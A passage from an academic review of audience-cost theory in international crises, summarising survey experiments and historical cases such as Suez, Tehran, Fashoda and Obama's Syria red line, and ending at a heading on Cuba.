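Voters who would punish a retreat make a threat more credible only if the target's government knows they would. Suppose again that 45 of 100 possible threateners are resolved and that an audience cost deters four in five bluffers from threatening in public. Then 56 governments still make public threats, and 45 of them are resolved. A target that understands the audience cost puts the chance of a genuine threat at 0.80 and yields, even in the example based on Kurizaki's model, where it yields to a public threat only above 0.7. A target that has never thought about the other country's voters stays at 0.45 and resists, so the audience cost does not help the resolved governments, and 45 of the 56 threats end in war.

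For audience costs to make a public threat more credible, the target must expect the leader to be punished at home for backing down and find the threat more believable because of it. Researchers can test both by asking people to judge a foreign leader instead of their own.

### Foreseeing the penalty

Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, reversed the roles in Tomz's experiment by making the respondents' own country the target. They surveyed 1,404 Americans in October 2025. In a scenario set in 2035, Country A objects to an American military base in Country B, its neighbour and rival. Half the respondents read that A's leader had threatened to remove the base by force unless the United States withdrew, and the other half read that the leader had made no threat. Everyone then learned that the United States had promised to keep the base and that A had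 done nothing.

Country A was a democracy in about half of the stories and a dictatorship in the rest. The researchers also varied its military strength, motives and interests, and randomly set the dispute in Europe or the Middle East. They specified the region because respondents might otherwise have pictured a European country when they read "democracy" and a Middle Eastern one when they read "dictatorship", and judged the region instead of the regime.

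Respondents answered questions in two stages, because they could not sensibly rate a threat's credibility once they knew it had failed. Before learning how the dispute ended, they said how likely A was to attack if the base stayed. Afterwards, they said whether A's people would approve of how their leader had handled the dispute.

| Effect of the threat, in percentage points | A is a democracy | A is a dictatorship |
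|---|---|---|
| Share who thought A's people would approve, once A had backed down | −27.1 | −30.0 |
| Share who expected an attack if the base stayed | +21.8 | +23.7 |

With both regimes combined, the empty threat lowered expected approval by 28.6 points. Americans therefore expect a foreign leader to lose approval at home for backing down. If anything, they expect a larger loss than the 16 points Tomz measured, but the two stories are too different for a close comparison.

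Regime type made no clear difference to either result, and both gaps between the democracy and the dictatorship slightly favoured the dictatorship. The reported significance tests imply a margin of error of about ten points on each gap. The experiment is therefore evidence against a large democratic advantage, but it does not rule out one of up to seven or eight points.

Respondents may have been right to expect disapproval in a dictatorship, since Takei and colleagues cite experiments in China and Russia in which citizens also objected to leaders who backed down. But disapproval is less dangerous to a ruler who faces no competitive election. Someone reasoning from audience costs might therefore be expected to discount the dictator's threat, but these respondents did not.

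The respondents may not have been reasoning from audience costs. Listeners also learn from a threat that the base matters to Country A and that its leader is considering force, even if an envoy delivers the threat in secret. The experiment had no group in which A threatened privately, so it cannot show how much of the rise of about 22 points came from the threat being public. The researchers also acknowledge that a public threat may bind a leader because other governments are watching, and comparing public with private threats would not rule this out.

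The expected penalty also combines the inconsistency cost with the belligerence cost. Takei and colleagues are right that this is immaterial to whether foreigners foresee a penalty, but it matters for credibility. A respondent who thought A's citizens would dislike the threat itself would have no additional reason to expect an attack.

### Comparing the two channels

Takei (2024), in *Audience Costs and the Credibility of Public versus Private Threats in International Crises*, made the missing comparison with a conjoint experiment on 1,203 US citizens. Respondents judge descriptions made up of several attributes, such as how a country delivered its threat, how hawkish its public is and how popular its leader is. A computer sets each attribute at random and independently of the others, so countries that threaten in public are, on average, no more hawkish than those that threaten in private.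 Any average difference in how respondents judge them therefore comes from whether the threat was public or private. The design can also show whether the effect of one attribute depends on another.

Both kinds of threat made respondents think the country more likely to stand firm. Public threats did more than private ones, but the effect was small.

The result for private threats is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of audience-cost theory, in which a private threat is cheap talk and doesn't change the listener's belief. It fits the models of Sartori and Trager, in which private messages carry information. But it could also arise because people tend to take statements at face value unless they have reason to doubt them. Governments that are used to being lied to may be less trusting than survey respondents.

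Takei also found that the effect of a public threat varies with domestic conditions such as hawkishness and the leader's unpopularity, and concluded that domestic audience costs explain the effect. The inference is reasonable, because if public threats were more credible only because foreign governments were watching, the mood of the threatener's voters should not matter. Theory gives a firmer prediction about hawkishness than about unpopularity. The surveys of citizens suggest that a public threat binds a leader more tightly when voters are hawkish, whereas an unpopular leader might be unable to risk losing more support or might have little left to lose.

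The small advantage in credibility does not mean that public threats achieve more than private ones. Takei's respondents were observers, so they had nothing to lose by giving way. In the example based on Kurizaki's model, the target yields to a private threat if it puts the probability that the threat will be carried out at 0.4 or more, but humiliation raises that threshold to 0.7 for a public threat. To offset this, publicity would have to raise the target's estimate by 0.3, which is much more than a small gain.

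### Threats, troops and Israeli legislators

Governments can also signal resolve by mobilising troops, and officials are the audience for their signals. In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018) tested a public threat, which ties hands, and a mobilisation, which sinks costs, on members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament. Both made the legislators think the country was more resolved, and both had the same kind of effect on the general public.

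How credible the legislators found a signal depended much more on their foreign policy dispositions than on how long they had served in politics or the military. A state that makes a threat therefore cannot assume that experienced officials will read it correctly. The same threat might persuade the defence minister but not the foreign minister, and the response would then depend on which of them won the argument.

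Observers also look at more than threats when judging a country's resolve. In Kertzer, Renshon and Yarhi-Milo's *How do Observers Assess Resolve?* (2021), a conjoint experiment, ordinary citizens relied heavily on a country's capabilities, stakes, signals and past actions. They judged democracies to be less resolved than autocracies, as did a group of elite decision-makers, again from the Knesset. This is the opposite of what one would expect from Fearon's suggestion about democracies.

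The 2021 result can be consistent with the later finding that regime makes no difference, because the 2021 study measured how resolved a country seems, while Takei and colleagues compared how much a threat increases the share of observers who expect an attack. Suppose that without any threat 30 percent of observers expect a democracy to attack and 45 percent expect a dictatorship to do so. If a threat adds 22 points to each, it is equally effective for both, but fewer observers still believe the democracy.

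Renshon, Yarhi-Milo and Kertzer (2023), in *Democratic Reputations in Crises and War*, surveyed Knesset members and six national samples in four democracies. Respondents consistently saw democracy as a much greater advantage in war than in a crisis. If foreign governments share this view, they may expect a democracy to fight well but still doubt that it will go to war.

### Signals that receivers ignore

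Surveys record what people say they believe, whereas the experiments in Quek's *Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (2016) measured what people do. A government that sends a costly signal has usually done other things that reveal its intentions, so the effect of the signal alone can't be isolated. Quek avoided this problem in three controlled experiments by randomly assigning senders high or low resolve and letting them sink costs. Senders with high resolve were more likely to sink costs, as the theory predicts, but receivers did not give way as the senders expected.

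Each side may have reasoned sensibly from its own position. The sender knows that the cost was painful and that it would not have borne such a cost over a trivial issue. The receiver can reach the same conclusion only by imagining what a bluffer would have done in the sender's place. This may be especially difficult with a sunk cost, which, unlike a penalty for backing down, doesn't affect what the sender will do next.

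Takei and colleagues note that their respondents, unlike Quek's, read the signal as the sender intended, and they leave open which kinds of costly signal produce a gap between intent and interpretation. One difference is that their respondents answered questions about a story, whereas Quek's had to decide whether to yield, which is harder than acknowledging a threat. Quek later found that sunk costs do add credibility when they are high, so the earlier gap probably does not hold generally. In that later paper, Quek still described the evidence on costly signals as mixed and remarked that policymakers rarely mention the logic of sinking costs when they send such signals.

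A leader who has staked a great deal on a public threat may expect the other side to recognize this and back down. If it doesn't, the leader faces an unexpected choice between war and humiliation.

### From respondents to cabinets

*Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (Kertzer 2022) pools 162 pairs of experimental treatments that researchers had tried on both political elites and ordinary citizens. It concludes that political scientists exaggerate how differently the two groups make decisions, and that many of the differences in their attitudes come from the makeup of the elite group rather than from expertise. The Knesset results are consistent with this. The common objection that the public knows too little about foreign policy to stand in for policymakers is therefore weaker than it seems, though a cabinet differs from a survey respondent in other ways.

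Cabinets deliberate as groups, unlike the individuals questioned in surveys. In a large experiment by Wayne, Mukaigawara and colleagues (2025), *Diplomacy by Committee*, groups started with a higher estimate of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, then changed their minds less in response to new information. For example, if an individual's estimate would rise from 40 to 55 percent after a threat, a group's might rise only from 50 to 55. On this evidence, surveys of individuals overstate how much any threat, public or private, raises estimates of resolve.

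A cabinet also needs a way to reach decisions. Kim, Palfrey and Zeidel (2025), in *Team Equilibrium in Crisis Bargaining Games*, had five-person teams and single players play a game that begins after one side has made a threat. The threatened side privately learns whether it is strong or weak, then chooses to fight or give in. If it fights, the threatener must fight too or back down. Some teams fought only if at least three members voted to, while others fought if even one did.

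The choice of voting rule could matter a lot. If each member votes to fight three times in ten, the first rule produces a fight 16 percent of the time and the second 83 percent. Real players adjust their votes to the rule, but Kim and colleagues still found significantly different outcomes under the two. Teams chose the best response to their opponents more often than individuals did. But the standard equilibrium, the kind of solution crisis models like Fearon's rely on, predicted behaviour worse than a model in which weak players and threateners chose at random.

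The small advantage that Takei measured for public threats would probably shrink among intelligence analysts, who know far more than survey respondents. A respondent reads a few lines of text in which the threat is the most striking fact, while an analyst may be able to count the threatener's tanks and read its cables. Brutger, Kertzer and colleagues (2023), in *Abstraction and Detail in Experimental Design*, reran several survey experiments and found that adding context weakened the effects.

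Foreign analysts might know better than any survey respondent how politically vulnerable a leader is at home, but even insiders misjudge public opinion. *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (Kertzer, Busby and colleagues, 2026) compared surveys of 4,852 American foreign policy elites with surveys of 13,687 members of the public, taken between 2004 and 2024. The elites consistently thought the public more isolationist than it was. If they also underestimate how much voters would resent a retreat, American leaders will feel less bound by their threats than they are. Foreign analysts, who often learn about American opinion from those same elites, could make the same mistake.

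Officials also judge threats by what they already think of the adversary. Takei and colleagues cite a 2014 book by Yarhi-Milo, which found that experienced leaders rely more on their existing beliefs and intuitions than on an adversary's signals. *The Price of Peace* reports a similar pattern among ordinary Americans in two survey experiments on the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. Costly signals were most likely to reassure the people who needed reassurance least, so they drove opinions further apart. The experiments tested reassurance, but if threats work the same way, they will mainly persuade governments that already believed the threatener was resolved. Governments that think their adversary is weak would be the hardest to convince, though they are the most likely to need a warning.

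## Historians' case studies: did public threats bind leaders?

Surveys record how people react to an invented leader, so researchers use process tracing to find out whether real leaders have felt bound by their public threats. They follow a crisis decision by decision through minutes, letters, newspapers and polls, and check at each step whether people acted for the reasons a theory gives. If audience costs decided a crisis, researchers should find a leader who made a clear public threat and feared punishment at home for retreating, and an opponent that gave way because it knew of that fear.

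Two studies looked for evidence that public threats bound leaders and found very little. *The Cost of Empty Threats* (Snyder and Borghard, 2011) examines crises since 1945 in which a democracy threatened an authoritarian state. *Audience Costs: An Historical Analysis* (2012), by the historian Marc Trachtenberg, covers a dozen great-power crises. The journal *Security Studies* followed Trachtenberg's article with a symposium, *Do audience costs exist?* (2012), in which Slantchev and others disputed his conclusions.

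### What would count as proof

A fall in a leader's approval after a retreat is weak evidence of audience costs by itself, because citizens who wanted war would have been angry even without a threat. Snyder and Borghard therefore looked for a "smoking gun", a case in which the public opposed military action before the threat and then explicitly punished its leader for not carrying it out. Such a public got the policy it wanted, so its anger would have to be about the broken threat. Snyder and Borghard could not find a clear case.

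Historians may be looking for audience costs where they are hard to detect. In the survey experiments, hawks cared far more than doves that a leader who had made a threat should carry it out. In a real crisis, however, historians can hardly separate a hawkish public's anger about the broken threat from its anger about the policy. The lack of clear evidence in the case studies therefore counts against the theory, but less than it first appears to.

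Snyder and Borghard studied the crises in which audience costs should have been easiest to see. Using the catalogue behind the International Crisis Behavior (ICB) data, they coded every post-1945 crisis involving the United States by how clear the threat was, whether a show of force backed it, and how the crisis ended. They surveyed other democracies' crises less formally. They then chose cases with a clear ultimatum or signs of domestic pressure, such as officials who privately feared punishment for backing down. The United States took part in 54 of the crises, more than twice as many as any other democracy. Snyder and Borghard acknowledged that American power could have made threats credible even if voters would not have punished leaders for backing down.

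Trachtenberg chose crises that involved great powers, at least one of them a democracy, and that ended without war. The course notes *Audience costs* list his cases, which run from the "War in Sight" scare of 1875 to the Berlin and Cuban crises of 1958–62. These criteria suit the question of whether audience costs help a democracy prevail, but they exclude crises in which publicity may have trapped governments into fighting, an outcome Fearon's model also predicts.

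According to Slantchev, Trachtenberg argued that democratic leaders in these crises did not generate audience costs on purpose, that their opponents ignored the public commitments they did make, and that other factors explain the outcomes better.

### Threats with a way out

Leaders seldom make the kind of threat the theory depends on. Snyder and Borghard cite a 1977 study in which Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing found no twentieth-century crisis where a leader used a threat to create a commitment he did not already have. Governments that issued unambiguous ultimatums had almost always already decided to fight. Others warned of "grave consequences" and left open when, where and how they would respond.

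Snyder and Borghard argue that leaders tend to prefer vague threats because, in a crisis, they are still learning how far the other side will go. An early ultimatum may add credibility, but it may also commit the leader to a war that a few more days of bargaining would have avoided. A vague threat lets the leader claim that the opponent's action was not the kind it covered, that a concession on another issue has made up for it, or that a boycott or a larger defence budget counts as the response.

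President Eisenhower's handling of the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1954–55 shows how domestic opinion can push a leader towards vagueness. Communist China was shelling islands held by the Chinese Nationalists, and Eisenhower hedged his public threats to win over doves at home. When he decided deterrence mattered more, he said the United States would use tactical atomic weapons "just as you would use a bullet or anything else". Protests followed at home and abroad. In March 1955 he told his advisers a war over the islands would be undesirable because allies would not support it and Americans would be divided. He then sent an admiral to propose that the Nationalists withdraw from the islands.

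Trachtenberg also found that leaders kept their threats vague and avoided publicity where they could. Slantchev (2012), in *Audience Cost Theory and Its Audiences*, replied that this evidence supports the theory's central assumption, because a leader who expected no penalty for retreating would have no reason to avoid a clear commitment. He added that later versions of the theory already allow for such caution. Kurizaki had shown why a leader might prefer a private threat, and Slantchev had modelled threats that prompt the target to strengthen its defences.

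Slantchev is right that leaders who hedge must expect to suffer for retreating, but their hedging does not show who they expect to make them suffer. A government that abandons an ultimatum also loses standing with its allies and enemies, whatever its own voters think. Snyder and Borghard argue that leaders avoid empty threats mainly because such threats are bad policy. Deciding between these explanations requires looking at what happened to leaders who committed themselves and then retreated.

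### Suez, 1956

The Suez crisis offers a rare example. In July 1956 Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalised the Suez Canal, which a British- and French-owned company had leased. Britain and France secretly arranged for Israel to invade Egypt, which it did on 29 October, giving them a pretext to intervene. They told both sides to withdraw ten miles from the canal within twelve hours and demanded that Egypt let their forces occupy positions along it. They threatened otherwise to intervene in "whatever strength may be necessary to secure compliance".

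Egypt refused. British and French aircraft bombed its airfields, and a small force landed at the northern end of the canal. The United States then threatened to cut off Britain's access to dollars from the International Monetary Fund when the pound was already in trouble. On 6 November Britain and France declared a ceasefire and began to withdraw, with the canal still under Egyptian control.

British polls from the period allow a comparison of opinion before and after the retreat.

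| When | Question | Yes or for | No or against |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1956 | Should Britain give Egypt an ultimatum and send troops if it refuses? | 34% | 49% |
| 1–2 November | Was Britain right to take military action? | 37% | 44% |
| December | Was Britain right to take military action? | 49% | 36% |
| December | Was Britain right to accept the ceasefire? | 53% | 34% (should have fought on) |

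The British public, which had opposed the ultimatum, thus approved of abandoning it. Shortly after the ceasefire, 53 percent agreed with how Prime Minister Anthony Eden had handled the situation. Eden resigned in January 1957 because of ill health, although some hawkish Conservatives may have encouraged him to go. His party increased its majority at the next election. In France, the share of people satisfied with Prime Minister Guy Mollet rose from 29 percent in July 1956 to 39 percent the following March.

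The Labour opposition attacked Eden for using force at all, and he also drew criticism for lying to Parliament about the arrangement with Israel. The Conservatives who objected to the ceasefire had wanted a military solution from the start. Snyder and Borghard conclude that both publics judged the policy itself and cared little whether it matched the threat.

Suez is a less complete test than Snyder and Borghard suggest, because Britain and France did attack. The two scholars follow Tomz in arguing that an inadequate use of force exposes a leader to a larger penalty. But in the survey experiments a partial response or a good excuse softened the penalty, and Eden had both, since his forces had attacked and American financial pressure gave him a reason to stop that voters could understand.

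### Tehran, 1979–80

President Jimmy Carter lost public support during a crisis in which he failed to carry out a threat. Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran on 4 November 1979 and held its staff hostage. Carter's approval rating almost doubled at first, from 32 to 61 percent, and Americans opposed military solutions. But by January 1980, 58 percent wanted stronger action. In a poll on 8 April, 77 percent said it had been a big mistake not to give Iran an ultimatum within the first 72 hours.

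Carter did not say publicly until 17 April that if a new set of sanctions failed, the only remaining step would be "some sort of military action". A week later he launched a rescue mission, which he described as humanitarian and not directed against Iran, but he had to call it off. No military action followed. In June 74 percent rated his handling of the crisis negatively, and in November he lost the presidency to the more hawkish Ronald Reagan.

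The best evidence that audience costs were not the main cause of the public's disapproval is that it had turned against Carter's policy before he threatened force to free the hostages. Public pressure helped push him into the threat. Snyder and Borghard searched the newspapers and found no direct complaint that his actions fell short of his threats against Iran. No pollster asked about this, so the broken threat may still have made things somewhat worse for him. Any effect on the election was probably small, since only 8 percent of voters said that the hostages were the main influence on their choice.

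Other American threats during the same crisis seem to have worked, including some that Carter's government delivered privately. It warned Iran of "extremely grave" consequences if anyone harmed the hostages or put them on trial, and it sent a second aircraft carrier. Iran's leader, Ayatollah Khomeini, then stopped threatening trials except as a response to an American attack. Gary Sick, who worked on the National Security Council staff, believed that the Iranian authorities had found the threat credible. Snyder and Borghard attribute the outcome to what the United States demanded, not to whether it made the threat in public. Iran could leave the hostages unharmed without giving up anything, whereas releasing them would have been a visible defeat. Schelling called the first kind of threat deterrence and the second compellence.

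### Agadir, 1911

The clearest example of punishment for retreat among Trachtenberg's cases comes from imperial Germany, which was not a democracy. During the second Moroccan (Agadir) crisis, Germany challenged France's growing control of Morocco. Its foreign secretary, Alfred von Kiderlen-Wächter, stirred up opinion at home to strengthen his bargaining position. When Germany settled, many Germans saw the outcome as a humiliating defeat, and the government, in Trachtenberg's words, "ended up paying a huge political price".

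Slantchev takes this as evidence that leaders sometimes deliberately expose themselves to audience costs and that retreat can then hurt them politically, as the theory assumes. Snyder and Borghard cite the part of Cameroon that Germany received in exchange for Morocco as an example of a concession that helps a leader save face, though it did not help enough in this case.

But Kiderlen's tactic did not win him the crisis. Trachtenberg thinks a speech by the British chancellor of the exchequer, David Lloyd George, had a major effect on the outcome. In his view, British leaders wanted Germany to know that they would go to war if it asked for too much, and were not trying to tie their own hands. Slantchev objects that Trachtenberg offers no evidence of how the German government interpreted the speech. If Britain was already willing to fight, as Trachtenberg believes, a private warning might have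 conveyed the same thing, but the crisis gives no way to compare public and private warnings.

### When publicity closed off a compromise

Publicity can make compromise harder even when the leader does not intend it to. In 1898 a small French expedition occupied Fashoda, on the upper Nile, and Britain demanded that it leave. Lord Salisbury, the British prime minister, was inclined to be flexible, but the news infuriated the public, and hard-liners in his cabinet pressed him to stand firm. He then published the diplomatic correspondence. Schultz quoted observers who thought that publishing it had locked the government into an uncompromising position.

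Trachtenberg argued that Salisbury probably published the documents to calm the public, whose opinion he thought "extremely overexcited", by letting people know the facts. Instead the documents set off a flood of speeches, after which the government could not make even minor concessions. Slantchev considers this result more important than the intention, because it shows a leader losing his freedom of action through publicity. Snyder and Borghard consider audience costs redundant here, because the public and much of the cabinet wanted a hard line before Salisbury published anything.

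Slantchev and Trachtenberg do agree that British military moves, not the speeches or documents, forced France to withdraw from Fashoda. The crisis is therefore reasonable evidence that publicity can constrain a leader, but poor evidence that it makes an opponent yield.

Scholars disagree more sharply about the Sino-Indian war of 1962. China and India had argued privately for some time about their mountainous border. Indians first learned of the dispute in September 1959, when their prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, published the correspondence. India refused to compromise and moved troops forward. On 20 October 1962 China attacked and drove the Indian forces back, then withdrew voluntarily a month later.

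The longer draft of Slantchev's reply, *Audience Costs Theory and Its Audiences*, interprets this case as an example of audience costs. In that account, the opposition forced Nehru to publish the letters, and the outcry then made concessions impossible on an issue that the two governments might have settled privately. China concluded that he had committed himself and attacked to show him that his policy was foolish. Nehru reportedly told a colleague that he would no longer be prime minister if he agreed to a territorial swap.

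Snyder and Borghard consider the Sino-Indian border dispute the strongest case for audience cost theory that they studied, but they still reject that explanation. Nehru had wanted an uncompromising settlement throughout, and he was so dominant at home that he was unlikely to lose office. When he ordered the forward deployments at the end of 1960, public interest in the border had died down, so voters were not pressing him to act. Indians were angry about what they saw as Chinese aggression, not about the prospect that Nehru might go back on his word. Both he and the public also wrongly expected India to win.

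Part of this dispute is about definitions. Snyder and Borghard count only the cost to a leader of breaking a threat. Slantchev's draft also allows for a cost that arises when a leader persuades citizens during the crisis that the issue is worth a confrontation. If he then gives way, they punish him for betraying the national interest as they have come to see it, whether or not he broke a threat. In a formal model, the two costs would have the same effect. Slantchev knows of no other explanation for why costs would grow during a crisis, as Fearon's model requires.

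The reason for voters' anger over a retreat matters little to a foreign government judging whether an opponent can back down, but it matters a great deal to a leader who hopes to gain credibility by making a public threat. If citizens punish any broken threat, announcing one is enough to bind him. If they punish only the abandonment of a cause they believe in, he must first convince them that the cause is worth fighting for, which he may fail to do if they are sceptical.

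### What opponents noticed

Audience costs make a threat credible only if the opponent recognises that the leader would suffer for backing down, and both studies found little evidence that opponents did. Snyder and Borghard suggest this is because people tend to see a foreign government as more unified than it is, and to attribute its conduct to its character rather than to the pressures on it.

During the Suez crisis, Nasser paid attention to British politics, but he took the public's influence over Eden as a reason to doubt the threat, which audience cost theory doesn't predict. According to his adviser Mohammed Heikal, Nasser cancelled plans to go into hiding and fight a guerrilla war after seeing film of a mass antiwar rally in London's Trafalgar Square. This fits Schultz's account of opposition parties, in which visible dissent weakens a threat.

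Mao Zedong seems to have misread Indian politics. Some scholars, drawing on a transcript of a 1959 meeting of the Chinese leadership, argue that he took criticism in the Indian press as proof that the Indian government supported rebels in Tibet. A leader who believes that a foreign government uses newspapers to express its own views is unlikely to think they constrain it.

In 1994, when President Clinton was preparing to invade Haiti, only 31 percent of Americans supported the operation. Haitian opponents gathered on the dock and shouted "Mogadishu!", a reminder that he had abandoned an intervention in Somalia after light casualties. Haiti's leaders still gave way. They faced a far stronger military, and Snyder and Borghard see no reason to think the leaders expected American voters to punish Clinton if he did not invade.

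The evidence from the Eastern Crisis of 1877–78 is more disputed. Britain threatened war to limit Russia's gains from the Ottoman Empire, and Russia made concessions. The Russian ambassador in London, Shuvalov, had advised his government not to let Britain's warlike statements and public opinion provoke it. Trachtenberg takes this as evidence that British public statements counted for little. But Shuvalov could have advised calm even if he believed that an angry public had left the British government little room to compromise. Slantchev also points out that the Russians could have believed in general that Britain was willing to fight without knowing how much they had to concede.

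Slantchev finds a contradiction in Trachtenberg's position. If public commitments bind leaders, opponents should learn to take them seriously. If opponents are right to ignore them, leaders have no reason to avoid making them. Public commitments could bind leaders while opponents ignored them only if opponents were "consistently and persistently dense".

A leader can have good reason to fear a commitment that his opponent underestimates, because he knows his own voters far better than a foreign government does. The contradiction Slantchev sees is therefore less severe than he suggests. Quek's experiments on sunk costs found a similar gap between senders and receivers. Slantchev's criticism of the evidence is stronger, because some of Trachtenberg's cases rest on a remark or two by one official.

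A public threat may appear to have worked when the other side yielded for different reasons. After the Second World War, Soviet troops stayed in northern Iran, the United States protested publicly, and in 1946 the troops left. Trachtenberg treats the American threats as effective. Slantchev's draft cites research in the Soviet archives which found that Moscow wanted an oil concession and decided to leave before the confrontation at the United Nations. On 4 April Iran announced an agreement that met the demand, though its parliament later reneged. A researcher who relied only on public sources would probably have credited public pressure with the withdrawal.

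### Why the archives may be silent

In *Still Looking for Audience Costs*, from the same symposium, Gartzke and Lupu question whether process tracing can settle the matter. A leader who makes a speech to commit himself has good reason not to record that aim, because citizens who learned of it would be less likely to punish him for backing down. He may also act on instinct, without ever spelling out how his words could affect his political future. A lack of documents is therefore weak evidence that a leader had no such aim.

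Gartzke and Lupu also criticise both studies for choosing easy cases, the crises where one would most expect audience costs to matter. If audience costs play no visible part in these crises, this suggests that they seldom matter, but it does not show that leaders are unable to use them. Gartzke and Lupu regret that neither study examines a crisis in which officials discussed tying their hands in public and decided against it, which would show that the officials understood the tactic.

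These objections apply much less to the other side's archives. An intelligence officer or ambassador who thinks a foreign leader has trapped himself has good reason to report it and no voters to mislead. The absence of such reports from the target's files is therefore stronger evidence against the theory than a similar absence from the threatener's. For this reason, Snyder and Borghard's fourth finding, that authoritarian targets did not reason as the theory assumes, deserves more weight than their evidence about leaders' motives. It would deserve still more if it rested on archives in Cairo, Tehran and Beijing instead of mostly on published histories and memoirs.

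Schultz attributes the missing evidence to the selection effect, and the "dark matter" label comes from his *Why we needed audience costs and what we need now* (2012). Snyder and Borghard think this defence claims too much, because leaders do sometimes fail to carry out threats, and researchers can see what happens to those leaders afterwards.

### Leaders who misjudged the cost

The selection effect hides audience costs only if leaders foresee them. Britain's conduct in the Schleswig-Holstein crisis suggests leaders may not foresee them. In July 1863 the prime minister, Lord Palmerston, told the House of Commons that anyone who attacked Denmark over its duchies would have to fight more than Denmark. Prussia and Austria invaded early the next year, and Britain stayed out. In July 1864 the House of Lords censured the government, which survived a similar motion in the Commons by only 18 votes.

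Schlesinger and Levy's 2021 study of the crisis found that British leaders seem not to have anticipated the domestic cost of their threat. If so, the cost was real but could not have made the threat credible in the way the theory describes. A penalty that a leader does not expect cannot stop him from bluffing, so the target cannot infer his resolve from his threat. The threat also failed to deter Prussia and Austria. Palmerston's government won the general election of 1865, so the political damage did not last long.

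*Audience Costs and the Vietnam War*, a forum by McAllister, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2014), examines two later cases in which presidents' public commitments went further than their private intentions. Trachtenberg suggested choosing cases in a new way, by looking for crises in which historians with no interest in the theory had described something like audience costs. Some historians had argued that President Kennedy's strong public rhetoric committed him to defending South Vietnam. Trachtenberg concluded that Kennedy did not feel locked in, although it is far from certain that he meant to withdraw after the 1964 election.

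Bronwyn Lewis studied President Nixon, who repeatedly said in public that he would do what was necessary to preserve South Vietnam. She sided with the historians who think he and his adviser Henry Kissinger wanted only a "decent interval" between the American withdrawal and the country's collapse. The forum's commentators broadly accepted that audience costs explain little about either president. Richard Betts was only "half convinced", because withdrawing without victory is not the same as accepting defeat. Robert Jervis and Fredrik Logevall thought domestic politics mattered a great deal to both presidents, but in broader and more complicated ways than the theory describes.

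We cannot tell from these cases how voters would have reacted, because Kennedy died before he had to choose and Nixon had left office by the time South Vietnam fell in 1975. If Nixon did want a decent interval before South Vietnam collapsed, he presumably thought an immediate collapse would look bad to someone. This suggests that he feared appearing to break a commitment but believed he could manage that appearance by delaying the collapse.

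President Obama's "red line" in Syria comes closer to the smoking-gun test, because polls show what Americans wanted before and after he held back. In August 2012 Obama said that the use of chemical weapons in Syria's civil war would be a red line and would change his calculations. A year later a sarin attack near Damascus killed many civilians. Obama announced that he had decided to strike but would first ask Congress to authorise it. In a Gallup poll in early September 2013, a little over a third of Americans favoured military action and about half opposed it.

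Before Congress had voted, Russia proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons, and Obama put the strikes on hold. About two-thirds of Americans approved of the decision in a Pew Research Center poll later that month. This suggests that the public, which had opposed force, did not punish Obama for failing to use it. His opponents criticised him for years over the red line, but many of them had wanted a tougher Syria policy anyway, just as the Conservative rebels had wanted a tougher policy over Suez.

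Obama also had most of the advantages that, judging by the experiments and earlier crises, make it easier for a leader to back down. His original warning did not say what he would do, he could point to a diplomatic gain, and he told reporters that the world, not he, had set the red line. A president who had promised air strikes by a certain date and then backed down without a concession from Syria might have fared worse.

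Syria agreed to surrender its declared chemical weapons stockpile even though public American polls showed that voters would be relieved if the president backed down. Its government had other reasons to give way, including American air power and the advice of its Russian ally.

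## Private threats and warnings in the diplomatic record

Private threats survive mainly in archives, sometimes alongside the receiving government's comments. Researchers can use such records to check whether a private message changed an official's mind and whether a public one would have done more.

### Berlin, 1958–63

Katagiri and Min (2018), in *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*, compared the two kinds of signal in the Berlin crisis. West Berlin lay more than 100 miles inside East Germany. In November 1958 and again in June 1961, Khrushchev threatened steps that would have let East Germany cut the Western powers' access to the city. Katagiri and Min digitised over 18,000 declassified documents to find out which Soviet signals made the White House believe the Soviet Union was more willing to use force. An April 2018 draft of their article describes the sources.

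| What they measured | Source | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Private Soviet statements | State Department cables, mostly from Bonn, Moscow and Berlin | 3,977 documents |
| Public Soviet statements | Broadcasts and press releases translated by a CIA service | 10,715 documents |
| White House judgements | Files in the Eisenhower and Kennedy libraries | 3,726 documents |
| Hostile actions | *New York Times* reports | 91 events, 81 of them halted or detained military convoys and transports |

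Katagiri and Min cut the documents into 300-word passages, read about 1,900 of them, and marked whether each conveyed Soviet willingness to use force over Berlin. They trained a statistical model on the marked passages to estimate, from the words used, the probability that each of the other 35,000 conveyed the same thing. They then checked whether White House files contained more such passages in weeks with more threats or hostile actions.

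Actions had the largest effect, followed by private statements, then public ones. In the draft, which separates out statements by senior Soviet officials, one more hostile action eventually raised the number of White House passages expressing worry by 12 to 15 percent of the weekly average. One more private threat raised it by 5 to 8 percent, and one more public threat by 2 to 3 percent. The average was only about two and a half passages a week, so statements of either kind had little effect.

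The ranking of private statements above public ones is less certain than the ranking of actions above both. For statements by senior officials, the margin of error on the public estimate includes an effect as large as the private estimate. The gap was somewhat clearer when Katagiri and Min counted every statement, whoever made it.

They attribute the ranking to noise. Public statements have to serve several audiences at once, and the Soviet Union made thousands about Berlin, so a serious threat was hard to pick out. A private message is addressed to one government. When Kennedy and Khrushchev began a secret correspondence in the autumn of 1961, Kennedy wrote that their letters could be free of Cold War polemics. In May 1972, Richard Nixon similarly told the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev to rely on what Nixon said in the private channel and not on what anyone else said, according to minutes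 quoted in Framel's *Assessing Credibility* (2023). The Berlin documents fit this explanation, since the model's scores varied more among public statements than among private ones.

The American diplomats who wrote the cables may have produced some of that difference. They would have reported the parts of a conversation that mattered to Washington, whereas the CIA service translated speeches and broadcasts in bulk. The cables also went to the government whose opinions the study measures.

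A private statement can also be influential without being true. In September 1962 Khrushchev told the West German ambassador, Hans Kroll, that he would sign a peace treaty with East Germany soon after the American elections and so end the Western occupation of Berlin. The model rated a cable about the conversation as a fairly clear sign of resolve, but Khrushchev never signed the treaty. Because the study covers threats by a one-party state, it also provides little evidence on whether a democracy's threats gain credibility from being public.

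### Cuba, 1962

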